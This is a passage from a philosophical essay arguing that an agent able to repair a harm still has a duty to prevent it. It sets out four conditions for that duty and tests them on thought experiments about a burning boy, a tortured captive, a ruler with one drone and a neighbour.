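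Sometimes, too, preventing a harm would lead to a worse one. Lovering imagines that Miller and Lewis could each save a boy from burning. Miller knows that if anyone saves the boy, the boy's uncle and accomplices will seize the boy, torture him and his siblings for weeks, and then burn them all. Miller may be right to stand back, even if he could pay for the best burn treatment in the world. Lewis knows nothing about the uncle and still has a duty to save the boy. Lovering uses the two cases to show that God might have a reason not to intervene that doesn't change our own duties. Miller's case also shows that being able to repair a harm doesn't settle whether one should have prevented it.

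Some harms are too small to create a duty to prevent them. A father who puts a plaster on his daughter's grazed knee could have prevented the graze by never letting go of her hand, but he would have been a worse father if he had.

A more defensible version of the rule leaves out the ability to repair altogether. An agent has a duty to prevent a horror when four conditions hold:

1. It knows that the horror is coming, or would know if it had taken reasonable care to find out.
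2. It can stop it.
3. It can do so without causing or allowing something comparably bad, and without a sacrifice great enough to excuse it.
4. The victim has not validly agreed to go through with it.

An agent that meets these conditions has a duty to prevent the harm, even if it can repair the damage afterwards. Its ability to repair is relevant mainly as evidence that it has the knowledge and power to prevent the harm. The third condition has to be vague because people disagree about cases such as the archer who would have to lose a hand.

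The prospect of repair can still affect whom the agent should save first. Suppose two men have each taken a captive, and the ruler has only one drone within reach. Without help, one captive will lose the use of her hands, which the ruler can restore, and the other will die. The ruler should send the drone to the captive facing death and heal the other afterwards. The possibility of later repair is a good reason to leave someone to suffer here, but only because the ruler can't save them both.

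In the original case, there is only one captive, and the ruler can reach her. The ruler knows what the man intends and can stop him without sacrificing anything, and the captive hasn't agreed to any of it, so the ruler should stop him before he starts.

If the ruler doesn't stop the torture, it still has the same duty an hour later. Suppose the torture is equally bad on each of the three days. Stopping the man after the first day would spare the captive about 53 of the 80, and the ruler's promise to make up for the whole 80 would not justify refusing. It would have to get her out, heal her, and admit that it should have come a day earlier.

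The neighbour's duty depends on what he can do. If the man is armed, the neighbour doesn't have to break down the door, but he should call someone who can. The ruler's announcement gives him no reason to go back to bed. If he believes it, he knows that the ruler won't stop the man and the neighbour may be the only person who will.
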